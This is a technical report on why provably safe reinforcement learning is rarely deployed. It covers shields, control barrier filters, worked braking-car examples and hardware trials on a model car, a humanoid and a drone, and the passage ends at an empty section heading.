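# Why provably safe reinforcement learning is rarely deployed: the cost of adapting it to each system and the limits of simple safety specifications

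## How provably safe reinforcement learning works and what it must be given

Provably safe reinforcement learning methods train and run a learning controller with a mathematical guarantee that it will not break a written safety rule. A safety layer between the controller and the machine provides this guarantee. It checks every action against a model of the machine and its surroundings, and blocks or changes any action it cannot show to be safe. It does this both during training, when the controller is most erratic, and afterwards. Researchers have built such layers for simulated cars, drones, power grids and robot arms, and a few groups have tried them on hardware, but working products rarely contain one. Much of the reason is that someone must first supply what the layer needs, including the model and the safety rule.

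Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. At each step, an agent (the learning program) observes the state of its environment, for instance a car's speed and the gap to the car ahead, and chooses an action, such as an acceleration. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. To learn which actions increase the reward, the agent has to try some whose results it does not yet know. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives this exploration as one reason why ordinary reinforcement learning offers no safety guarantee. According to the paper, penalising bad actions helps, but even a trained agent acting on its best current knowledge may choose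 an unsafe one.

### Soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees

The term "safe reinforcement learning" covers claims of very different strength. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees.

A soft constraint puts safety into the learning objective, either as a penalty in the reward or as a budget on expected cost. In the budget version the agent maximises its reward subject to

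E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

where c is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ (1 for a collision, say, and 0 otherwise), γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and d is the budget. An expectation is an average. Leaving the discount aside, a policy that crashes on one trip in a thousand meets a budget of one crash per thousand trips. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to such budgets on exactly this ground: they still permit rare catastrophic failures on individual runs. Their attraction is that nobody has to write down a model, since the agent learns about danger by running into it. That is fine in a simulator. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) gives an example from simulated car-following. Two policies trained without a safety layer, one of them under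 a cost constraint, closed in on the lead car, braked too late and hit it. The policy behind a safety layer slowed down first.

A probabilistic guarantee requires the state to stay inside a safe set for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. This differs from a cost budget, although *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitably chosen cost can imply the probabilistic version. Vignola, Lee and colleagues give an example in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their algorithm draws a finite number of guesses about how the system might behave and accepts only plans that respect the constraints under all of them. Under regularity conditions, this gives safety with high probability throughout learning. They ran the algorithm in simulation and on real robots.

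A shield (a safety layer computed from a finite model and a formal specification) can apply a risk threshold at every step and still allow a total risk well above it. Such a shield permits an action if, afterwards, the agent could still keep the probability of disaster within the next h steps at or below the threshold ε. The limit of h steps is needed because any small recurring risk becomes a near-certainty given enough time. In a toy problem from Könighofer and colleagues, a risky action leads to a bad state one time in ten, a safe action never does, and the specification allows a total risk of 0.1 over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at the first step because the agent could play safe from then on, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. An agent that takes the risky action all four times runs a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%.

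Hard guarantees require the probability of failure to be exactly zero, given the model. In this report, "provably safe" means a guarantee of this kind that holds in training as well as in use. Such guarantees make a system more cautious. In one simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone flew near buildings in a wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building and earned less reward than with thresholds of 3% or 5%, which let it pass between the buildings at a slightly larger distance. A worst-case model does not distinguish rare gusts from common ones. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as collisions or the voltage limits of a power grid, and warns that they need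 accurate models and some tolerance for conservative behaviour.

### The safety function and the induction argument

Proving the neural network itself safe during training was impractical in 2020. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* reports that the best tools then available failed to verify any of its networks within half an hour, and training changes the network constantly. Tools have since improved. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) analysed small car-following networks, taking between 47 seconds and five minutes for each, and found that one of them, with four layers of 64 units, could cause a crash. But their method checks a finished network and offers no protection while the network is learning.

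A safety layer lets engineers avoid verifying the neural network itself. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes an automated car in which a nominal controller, which can be any algorithm, requests an acceleration, and a safety controller passes the request on or overrides it. Engineers then have to verify only the safety controller's decision logic.

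That logic relies on a safety function, φ(s,a), which returns 1 if the verification method has shown that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The verified actions in a state are the set A_φ(s) = {a : φ(s,a) = 1}. The function can return 0 for a safe action if the method is too coarse to prove it safe, but it must never return 1 for a dangerous one. The verified actions are therefore a subset of the safe actions, and the size of that subset depends on the quality of the verification.

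Looking one step ahead would not be enough, since a car can be free of any collision now and half a second from now and still be past saving. The safety function therefore returns 1 only if every state that the action could lead to meets two conditions:

- it satisfies the safety specification;
- it has at least one verified action of its own.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in a state that satisfies the specification and has a verified action. The layer allows only verified actions, so by the definition just given, every possible next state also satisfies the specification and has a verified action. The same reasoning applies at each later step until the run ends.

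The definition looks circular, because whether an action counts as verified depends on whether later actions do. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. One is to compute in advance a control-invariant set, which is a set of states that suitable actions can always keep the system inside. An action is then verified if all its possible next states lie in the set. The other is to predict ahead for a limited time and require that the prediction end in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as standstill.

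The induction does not refer to the policy, so the conclusion holds even if the network is untrained, badly trained or choosing actions at random. The conclusion does depend on the starting state and on the model used to work out the possible next states.

### A braking car

Take a car that travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.5 s, and whatever it decides it must carry out until the next decision. The specification is that it must not hit the obstacle. To check an action, the layer adds the distance the car covers during the half second to the distance it would then need to stop under full braking. With speed v, acceleration a, decision interval T and braking power B, the gap required is

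v·T + ½·a·T² + (v + a·T)² / (2B).

| Action | Speed after 0.5 s | Distance covered in 0.5 s | Stopping distance after that | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s | 4.375 m | 5.625 m | 10 m |
| Hold speed | 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 11 m/s | 5.25 m | 12.1 m | 17.35 m |

At a gap of 16 m, the safety function returns 1 for braking and for holding speed, and 0 for accelerating, so the layer forbids only acceleration. If the car accelerated anyway, half a second later it would be 10.75 m from the obstacle, moving at 11 m/s and needing 12.1 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it would hit the obstacle at about 3.7 m/s, roughly two seconds after the decision to accelerate.

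If the car holds its speed instead, the gap is 11 m at the next decision. Holding speed again would require a gap of 15 m and accelerating would require 17.35 m, so braking is the only verified action left. If the car keeps braking, it stops with 1 m of the gap left. The control-invariant set here is the set of states where the gap is at least v²/(2B), the distance the car needs to stop if it brakes immediately.

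Teuber and colleagues prove conditions of this form for a car that follows another one driving at constant speed, with v as the speed at which the gap closes. (Their conditions for holding speed and accelerating are strict, so the gap must exceed 15 m and 17.35 m respectively.) The proof covers trips of any length. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses the same driving task to repair faulty networks, and gives a rough idea of how much it helps to know the boundary beforehand. In one setting, the repair took 163 seconds when the program neither had nor learned the set of doomed states, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start. School physics is enough to work out that set for a car on a straight road, but not for most other systems.

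### Replacement, projection and masking

If the car can now choose any acceleration between −5 and 2 m/s², the formula allows everything up to about 0.87 m/s² at a gap of 16 m and a speed of 10 m/s. The unconstrained policy would output 2 m/s². Designers can handle this in three ways.

Action replacement discards the 2 and substitutes a verified action. The layer may take this action from a fallback controller, a simple verified controller that here applies full braking, or draw it at random from the range between −5 and 0.87. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replacement is often the easiest method to implement because the layer has to find only one safe action.

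Action projection replaces the proposed action with the closest verified one, here 0.87. In general, the layer solves a small optimisation problem at every step, minimising the distance between the proposed and corrected actions subject to φ = 1. This changes the action as little as possible, but it leaves the car right on the edge of the permitted range. It also means that outputs of 1, 1.5 and 2 all reach the car as 0.87 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 1 was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty is about 1.27 for an output of 2 and about 0.02 for an output of 1, so the agent can tell them apart again.

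Action masking acts earlier, restricting the policy's choice to verified actions. This is easy when there are only a few possible actions. If the policy gives braking a probability of 0.2, holding speed 0.3 and accelerating 0.5, but only the first two are verified, the mask sets the probability of accelerating to zero and rescales the others to 0.4 and 0.6. With continuous actions, the layer needs the whole permitted range, not just one action within it, and must map the policy's output into that range.

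Which of the three methods works best seems to depend on the task. Krasowski and colleagues compared them on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that could move only in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All three kept the system safe throughout. Replacement gave the highest reward on average, and adding a penalty for triggering the safety layer improved results further. Projection still needed a backup because small numerical errors could leave its optimisation problem without a solution. Their version of continuous masking could handle only box-shaped sets of actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extended masking to convex sets, which can follow the true shape of the permitted actions more closely. On a task of steering round an obstacle to a goal, its best mask reached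 an average return of 18.6, against −60.2 for replacement. On the planar quadrotor, the two performed about equally well.

The three methods differ in how well the agent learns, but they give the same safety guarantee because they all use the same function φ. Someone has to construct φ for each system.

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not limit how well a safe agent can perform. Their perfect filter changes an action only if it would take the system out of the largest set of states from which failure is still avoidable. If this filter is in place during both training and use, a learning algorithm that converges to the best policy in the filtered environment matches the long-run performance of the best policy that never fails. In their experiments with a simulated wheeled robot, a valid filter played each action forward and checked that the robot could still come to a stop.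 It allowed no violations in either of two tasks, and the trained policies did as well as or better than unfiltered ones. A neural-network approximation of the filter allowed some violations, though fewer than methods without a filter.

The theorem assumes that the perfect filter exists and that the designer has it. A layer for the braking car that required 25 m before letting the car hold its speed would be just as safe, but the car would be slower. When a safety layer reduces long-run performance, the cause is therefore probably a crude model or a crude computation of safe actions.

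### What each new system requires

Before a layer of this kind can protect a particular machine, its builders need the following:

- A conformant model, that is, one whose predicted behaviours include everything the real system can do that matters for safety. It may be much simpler than reality, provided it errs on the side of allowing too much. If a wet road cuts the car's braking to 4 m/s², the three required gaps rise to 12.5, 17.5 and about 20.4 m, and a layer built for 5 m/s² would approve holding speed at 16 m, after which no braking could prevent a collision. Where no conformant model exists, Krasowski and colleagues state flatly that the method does not apply.
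- A computation of safe actions that finishes before each decision falls due. For the car it is one line of arithmetic. For a machine with many interacting parts it can be the hardest item on the list, and Stolz and colleagues concede that obtaining the safe set can be a major challenge in practice.
- A fallback controller that keeps the system safe from any verified state. Braking serves for a car and landing may serve for a drone, but some systems have no such obvious resting state. A layer that can pick directly from a known set of verified actions may do without a separate fallback, though it still needs the assurance that the set is never empty.
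- State estimates with bounded error. If the car's sensor may be off by 1.5 m, the layer has to read a measured gap of 16 m as 14.5 m, and must then forbid holding speed as well.
- A specification, the formal statement of what the system must never do or must always do. "Do not hit the obstacle" is about as simple as one gets.

This work depends more on the machine and its surroundings than on the task. Oh and colleagues point out that one filter can be used with any number of policies as long as the system's dynamics and the set of failures stay the same. A delivery firm could keep the same filter when it retrained its drones for new routes, if those routes brought no new hazards. A different drone would need a new model, and most of what depends on the model would have to be redone.

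Krasowski and colleagues closed their survey with five obstacles to wider use. Some approaches, especially their verification methods, need too much computation for real-world use. It is unclear how correcting actions affects convergence to the best policy, and results for some learning algorithms depend heavily on what the agent learns from after a correction: its proposed action, its proposed action with a penalty, the corrected action, or the last two together. The field lacks common benchmarks, especially complex ones. Safety specifications vary little, and most require the system to stay near a set point or to reach a target while avoiding forbidden states, whereas real traffic rules include requirements such as waiting at a red light and moving off safely but promptly at a green one. Finally, the methods require expert knowledge of verification, though Krasowski and colleagues hope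 that modular and more automatic tools will reduce this need.

Theory has since made progress on convergence, with a theorem by Oh and colleagues and an analysis of aliasing by Markgraf and colleagues. Better learning theory does little to reduce the need for computation, specifications and expertise, which builders face again with each new kind of machine.

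## How far it has been tried outside simulation

Few research groups have met all these requirements on a real machine. Krasowski and colleagues found 620 papers in a literature search for their survey, kept 160 after screening, and judged 47 of those to be provably safe, some only if disturbances stay within assumed bounds. According to the survey's table of applications, 27 of the 47 used a high-fidelity simulation, which imitates a real system in detail, and about six, or roughly one in eight, included a physical experiment. One paper had both and 15 had neither.

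Krasowski and colleagues published the journal version of the survey in 2023, so the count misses later work. It also doesn't explain why the number is so low. Much reinforcement learning research stays in simulation, with or without a guarantee, because simulators are cheap and fast. Without a similar count for ordinary reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell how much the guarantee contributes to the low number.

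More recent assessments are similar. In November 2025, Könighofer and colleagues wrote that the first papers on shielded reinforcement learning appeared in 2018, that early applications were in computer games, and that robotics and autonomous driving had followed only recently. They called these uses "first steps". In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write that shielding has seen little use even within reinforcement learning research, and they mainly blame a lack of convenient tools. Both also co-wrote the 2025 article, so the two papers are closer to one informed opinion than two. They were also presenting a new tool, which gave them a reason to stress the lack of convenient ones. But people who build shields would probably know of major deployments and have good reason to mention them.

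### A shield on a model racing car

In one of the physical experiments that the survey counted, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, put a shield on an F1TENTH car, a model racer 51 cm long. The car had to drive to a goal with an obstacle in the way. A policy chose its speed, up to 0.5 m/s, and its steering angle, and the car's own processor checked each choice in three steps:

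1. Starting from the measured state and its possible error, it predicted a set containing every state that the car could reach within two seconds, for all permitted commands and all disturbances within the assumed bounds.
2. Where this set overlapped an obstacle, it worked out which commands could cause the overlap.
3. If the policy had chosen one of those commands, it switched to the closest command that avoided the obstacle.

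This is action projection, with the safe actions computed while the car drives. Finding the corrected command took 0.14 s on average, and the car could travel at most 7 cm in that time.

The prediction model had only five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and the internal state of the speed controller. Kochdumper and colleagues recorded the real car driving and set the bounds on disturbances and measurement errors wide enough to account for the recordings. The guarantee therefore assumes that disturbances and errors are never larger than they were on those drives.

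In the drives that the paper shows, the policy hit the obstacle without the shield and reached the goal with it. This is good evidence that the computation fits on a small on-board processor and that the policy can still finish its task when the shield corrects it. It is weak evidence of reliability over many drives, which the paper tests in simulation. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the policy caused ten collisions without the shield and none with it. The shielded policy also reached its goal slightly more often, in 1,925 scenarios compared with 1,907.

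The basic guarantee covers only two seconds. The shield checks that the car can avoid the obstacle for that long, but not that it will still have a safe action at the end, so the induction argument no longer extends the guarantee indefinitely. This hardly matters at half a metre per second, because the car can probably stop within centimetres, but it would matter a great deal at motorway speed. Kochdumper and colleagues describe two repairs. A separate fail-safe planner can take over when the shield finds no safe command, or the shield can accept only plans that end with the system at rest in a safe state.

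The guarantee did not cover training either, because the policy learned in simulation without the shield, on four maps similar to the real one. Kochdumper and colleagues did train a different policy with the shield, for a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane. It broke no constraints during training and converged after 400,000 steps, while a policy that learned from penalties needed two million. They suggest that such a policy could train directly on a physical drone. The idea is not far-fetched, since 400,000 steps at one decision every 0.02 s would take a little over two hours of flying, but they tested the drone only in simulation.

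### A humanoid that trains with a filter and walks without one

A humanoid robot is much harder to model than a small car. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, worked with the Unitree G1, a commercially sold humanoid, and used a safety layer based on a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The layer, which they call a filter, requires that

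dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant. If h is the clearance between the robot and an obstacle, the rule limits how fast the robot may approach. With α at 1 per second, the robot may close in at up to 0.5 m/s from half a metre away, but only at 0.1 m/s from ten centimetres. When the policy proposes a velocity that breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest velocity that satisfies it.

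The rule assumes continuous time, while a simulator moves in steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that the filter still works almost as well in steps:

h(qₖ) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ·h(q₀) − μ(Δt)/(αΔt).

Here qₖ is the robot's position after k steps and μ is an error term. The first part of the bound shrinks with each step but never becomes negative if the robot starts in the safe set. The second part arises because the robot moves in discrete steps, and it approaches zero as the steps get shorter. At any step length used in practice, the bound allows the robot to overshoot the edge of the safe set slightly.

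The larger gap is between the theorem's model and the physical robot. The theorem covers a single integrator, a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. A G1 has to shift its weight and take steps, and the policy controls it by setting target positions for 12 joints in its lower body. The proof does not show that the legs will produce the velocity the filter commands. Yang and colleagues chose a simplified model deliberately, arguing that methods which need accurate models are less practical for humanoids, whose dynamics are complex and uncertain.

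The filter also runs only during training, in simulation, so the policy acts alone on the robot. To prepare the policy for this, Yang and colleagues added a safety term to the reward, which penalises it for proposing velocities that the filter has to correct. They tested the idea on a simulated point robot crossing a flat area with obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

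| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Switching off the filter raised the failure rate of the policy trained with both from 1.0% to 7.3%. The policy trained with only the filter did worse without it than a policy trained with no protection. It had presumably come to depend on the filter's corrections, because its reward did not penalize proposing unsafe velocities.

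The figures also suggest that most of the caution the policy kept without the filter came from the reward. When the filter was off during testing, training with both the filter and the safety reward improved success by only 0.8 percentage points over training with the reward alone, a difference that could easily be chance in 1,000 layouts. The filter seems to have helped more when the point robot's movements were randomly disturbed, with success rates of 91.7% with it and 87.6% without it. But a penalty in the reward is a soft constraint, so testers can observe how safely the policy behaves on the robot, but they have no proof that it is safe.

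When the operator commanded the G1 to walk into an obstacle, the robot changed its velocity and went round it. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors without seeing them, relying on measurements of its own joints and movement. On steps 30 cm high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the safety method, but climbed and descended them when using a policy trained with it. Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for the physical runs, so the results are hard to compare with the simulated figures.

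Yang and colleagues say they left the filter off the robot because its estimates of its own state are noisy and a humanoid has little computing power to spare. With one constraint, their filter is a single short formula that takes little computation, so noise was probably the bigger problem. The model car's measurements were noisy too, but its shield allowed for bounded prediction errors. Doing the same for a walking robot would require trustworthy bounds on many more quantities, and would probably make the robot move more cautiously.

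### A probabilistic bound for a humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same humanoid and a Crazyflie, a very small drone, but its safety mechanism acts on the updates to the policy during training, with no layer that checks individual actions. Before each update, the algorithm uses a batch of simulated runs to estimate how well the policy performs, how far it is from breaking the safety constraint, and how both would change with the network's parameters. It then picks, from the updates it estimates will satisfy the constraint, the one closest to the update that would most improve performance.

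The paper proves that if the first policy satisfies the constraint, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ every policy over the next K updates violates it by at most a certain margin. Here δ is the chance of a bad estimate at any one update. The margin shrinks as the number of simulated runs grows, but bias in the estimates keeps it from reaching zero. If the first policy is unsafe, the theorem guarantees only that the violation decays towards that margin, whereas a safety layer protects even an untrained policy.

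The constraint is also weaker than a hard one, because it limits only an average over runs or the probability of an unsafe run. The theorem applies only to the environment in which the policy trains. For both robots that was a simulator, with random variations in things like friction and delays to prepare the policy for reality, so the proof does not extend to the physical robot.

Even in the simulator, the experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions. One condition is a minimum number of runs per update, which grows with the size of the network. For a network with 100,000 parameters, an error tolerance of 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, the formula requires about 530 million runs before each update, assuming that no quantity in the estimates exceeds 1 in size. The paper acknowledges that its experiments use fewer runs than required and break a condition on the size of the updates, and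 that it has no tight bounds on the bias of its estimates. It also describes the guarantees as loose compared with the safety it observed, so failing to meet the conditions does not mean that the policies were dangerous.

In simulation, the policies broke their constraints much less often than policies from proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm. But on a squatting task, the standard algorithm did about equally well once it had a safety penalty with a well-chosen weight. The new method's advantage is avoiding the search for that weight, which varies a lot from task to task. On hardware, the G1 squatted and crawled within set height limits, and the Crazyflie avoided obstacles moving towards it. The paper describes no filter running on either robot.

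### What the hardware tests gave up

The model car drove under a hard guarantee that covered two seconds at a time. This was possible because the car was slow and could be described with five variables. The humanoid projects accepted weaker guarantees in order to handle a much more complicated machine. Yang and colleagues' proof covers a point robot with a filter that the real robot does not have. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the hard guarantee with a probabilistic one and tests it under conditions its theorem does not cover. The sampling-based algorithm of Vignola and colleagues also ran on real robots, and it too guarantees safety only with high probability.

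In the car, humanoid and drone tests described here, the policy learned in a simulator. Yang and colleagues trained on 4,096 simulated robots at once, and a fall in a simulator damages nothing. A guarantee that covers training was one of the main attractions of provably safe reinforcement learning, but it has little practical value for a team that works this way. It would matter more where no good simulator exists, or where a machine has to keep learning after delivery. These teams could still use protection on the finished robot, where noise and complicated dynamics cause the most trouble.

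### Commercial use

None of these papers describes a commercial deployment with a hard guarantee, and Könighofer and colleagues list none among the applications of shielding. University groups ran the car, humanoid and drone tests, but BP and Dow Chemical helped fund the work of Yang and colleagues, in which the finished robot runs without a filter.

This is limited evidence about commercial use, because Krasowski and colleagues counted research papers and did not look for products. A company could put a verified layer around a learning controller without publishing anything about it. Companies can also surround learned software with unverified monitors and fallback controllers, and an outsider might not be able to tell the difference. Provably safe reinforcement learning may therefore be in commercial use, but the research literature contains little documentation of it.

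## Modelling each system, its surroundings and its sensors

The guarantee on the model racing car held only while disturbances stayed within the range seen on its test drives. Every hard guarantee has a similar condition, because a safety layer checks actions only against a model of the machine. Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

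### The braking car on a wet road

At a gap of 16 m and a speed of 10 m/s, the braking car's layer approved both braking and holding speed. Suppose rain has cut the car's real braking deceleration from the assumed 5 m/s² to 3 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s now takes 10²/(2 × 3), or about 16.7 m, so no action is safe. If the car brakes at once, it hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. If it first holds its speed for half a second, which the layer also allows, it hits at about 5.8 m/s.

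The layer would also detect the problem late. While the car brakes as hard as it can, the remaining gap still exceeds what a car with good brakes would need, so the layer keeps approving full braking for two seconds. It first finds no verified action at 2.5 seconds, when less than 40 cm remain. The arithmetic and the induction argument are correct, but the argument assumes that the car starts in a state from which it can still stop, and this car was never in such a state.

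A designer could allow for weaker brakes from the start. The table shows what that costs.

| Weakest braking the layer allows for | Gap needed to stop from 10 m/s | Gap needed to hold 10 m/s | Highest speed the car may hold at a gap of 16 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (dry road) | 10 m | 15 m | 10.4 m/s |
| 3 m/s² (wet road) | 16.7 m | 21.7 m | 8.4 m/s |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 50 m | 55 m | 5.2 m/s |

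A layer built for ice is valid on all three roads, but it requires a gap of 55 m on a dry road, where 15 m would be enough. Wider bounds keep the guarantee valid but shrink the set of verified actions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, the agent can perform only trivial safe actions, such as standing at the side of the road forever. A sensor that distinguished wet roads from dry ones would let the layer switch between rows of the table, but the guarantee would then also depend on that sensor.

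### Choosing features and bounding errors

Modelling starts with deciding what to leave out. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the drone's destination, which makes the model much smaller, but the model still has to include wind. The choice depends on the specification as well as the machine. If the drone also had to land with some charge left, temperature might matter, since cold weakens batteries. The braking car's model included only gap and speed, but the road surface turned out to matter too.

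The model also needs bounds on whatever its equations get wrong. Krasowski and colleagues model a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and two bounded disturbances, one on each direction of acceleration. They expect their results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often describe a complex machine by a simple model plus a disturbance term. This is plausible, but someone still has to find the right size of that term for each machine. Their experiment could not test this step, because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the safety computation used. It therefore could not have exposed a bound that was too tight.

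Modest allowances for error add up. Suppose the braking car's brakes may be 10% weaker than specified, its true speed may be 5% above the reading, and its gap sensor may be off by 1.5 m. A worst-case layer has to assume all three errors at once, so the gap the car needs to hold its speed at a reading of 10 m/s rises from 15 m to 19 m. Krasowski and colleagues mention that letting the bound vary with the state and the action, and learning its size from data, would recover some of this extra distance. A car might then need a large allowance only at high speed, where its equations fit worst.

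The behaviour of other drivers, pedestrians and aircraft is harder to bound than that of brakes. One option is to assume they will act as dangerously as the model allows. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone sharing a small grid with a second drone, which they modelled as if it were trying to cause a collision. The guarantee then holds for anything the second drone can do in the model. The shielded agent never crashed, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed to reach a similar reward.

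Unlike the drone, a car in traffic often has no room to get away, and a pedestrian on the pavement could always step into the road, so under a worst-case model the car's only safe action may be to stay parked. Designers often weaken the specification to what Krasowski and colleagues call legal or passive safety, under which an unavoidable crash caused by someone else does not count as a violation.

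The alternative is to assign probabilities to other agents' behaviour, which also works for parts that occasionally break. Könighofer and colleagues point out that assuming sensors never fail is too optimistic, while assuming they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. But the probabilities have to come from data, and they make the guarantee probabilistic too. Without that data, a worst-case model may be the only choice.

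### Testing the model against recordings

Engineers then need evidence that the model is conformant. Researchers who predict a system's behaviour with sets of possible outcomes use a precise version of this requirement, called reachset conformance. Take a test case, meaning a starting state and a sequence of inputs. Let Rₖ(model) be the set of all outputs that the model can produce at time step k, and Rₖ(real) the set that the real system can produce. The model is conformant if

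Rₖ(real) ⊆ Rₖ(model)

for every time step and every test case. Verification, as *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it, means checking that the model's sets do not overlap the unsafe region. If they stay clear of it, the real system's sets must do so too, because they lie inside. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), conformance of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for carrying safety properties over from a model to the real system.

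Nobody can compute Rₖ(real) for a physical machine, so engineers record the machine at work and check that every measurement falls inside the predicted set. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) does this for robots that touch things, using a model that switches between sets of equations. It looks for the parameters and error bounds that give the smallest predicted sets still enclosing all the measurements. Small sets leave the agent more freedom but little margin for a run slightly worse than any on record.

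Suppose engineers record 300 emergency stops of the braking car, all on dry roads, with decelerations between 5.0 and 5.6 m/s². A model with exactly that range passes the test but fails on the first wet road, where the car decelerates more slowly. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* acknowledges that engineers can check conformance for a finite set of samples but cannot prove it in general. Even if the 300 stops were a fair sample of all the roads the car will drive on, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, only exceptions more common than about one stop in a hundred. A hard guarantee for a physical machine therefore always rests partly on testing, however rigorous the proof.

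*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) notes that engineers often do not know a real system's true starting state and inputs exactly. A measurement outside the predicted set may then mean that the model is wrong, or only that the run began in a slightly different state than recorded. If the conformance test computed the predicted sets with a coarse method that makes them large, some measurements may have fitted only because of that coarseness. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* therefore requires the later safety check to use the same method or one that gives even larger sets.

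### Perception as part of the model

The safety function needs a state, such as a gap and a speed, but a camera supplies only pixels. Another component, usually a neural network, has to convert the image into positions. The safety layer then contains a neural network that engineers have to verify, which is the task the layer was supposed to spare them.

Much of the early research avoided this problem by reading the exact positions of objects from the simulator. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) presents VSRL, a method designed to work without them. Before the agent starts learning, VSRL trains an object detector on synthetic images. A program makes these images from only one picture of each dangerous object and one background, pasting the objects in at random positions and angles. During learning, the detector estimates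 where the dangerous objects are, and a monitor derived from a computer-checked proof tests each proposed action against those positions. If an action fails, VSRL substitutes a random verified one. The policy still sees the whole image, so it can learn to collect rewards from objects that the detector ignores.

The safety theorem assumes that the detector places every dangerous object within a distance ε of its true position. It also assumes a correct model of how things move, a safe start, and at least one safe action in every state that the agent reaches by safe actions. In the simplest example, a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle, the monitor allows an acceleration a if

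2B(g − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv),

where g is the measured gap and ε now allows for the error in it. Rearranged, this is the braking car's formula with ε added to the required gap, so a perception error of known size is easy to absorb.

Hunt and colleagues tested VSRL on four simple simulated tasks, including car-following and finding a goal among obstacles. VSRL took no unsafe actions during training, while a standard learning algorithm took between 3,733 and 13,983, depending on the task. The two earned about the same reward in three of the tasks, and in car-following VSRL earned 967 while the standard algorithm earned 529.

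They describe their assumptions as mild and reasonable for most practical systems. That seems fair for these tasks, where the scenes are visually simple and the objects never change size, but doubtful for a camera on a real street. The bound ε covers small errors in an object's detected position, but not objects that the detector misses. The VSRL detector lists an object only if its score reaches 0.5. If a similar detector gave a pedestrian in dark clothes a score of 0.4, the monitor would test the car's action as if the pedestrian were not there.

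This is why camera input undermines most guarantees. Engineers can bound a distance sensor's error from its physics and from tests. To bound an object detector's error the same way, they would have to prove a statement about every image a camera could capture on a street, and no mathematical description of those images exists. Krasowski and colleagues accept that a provably safe system also needs a verified perception module. Könighofer and colleagues say that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

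*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee. Its shield uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's single estimate of the state into a set of estimates that contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it would allow that action in every state in the set. The paper applies the shield to an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways.

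The chosen probability applies to each observation separately, so at 99% and ten observations a second, the set would miss the true state about once every ten seconds. A miss does harm only if the shield then allows a dangerous action. Raising the probability makes the sets larger, so the shield permits fewer actions. The calibration depends on labelled examples, and it may not hold in fog if all the examples came from clear days.

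### Several candidate models

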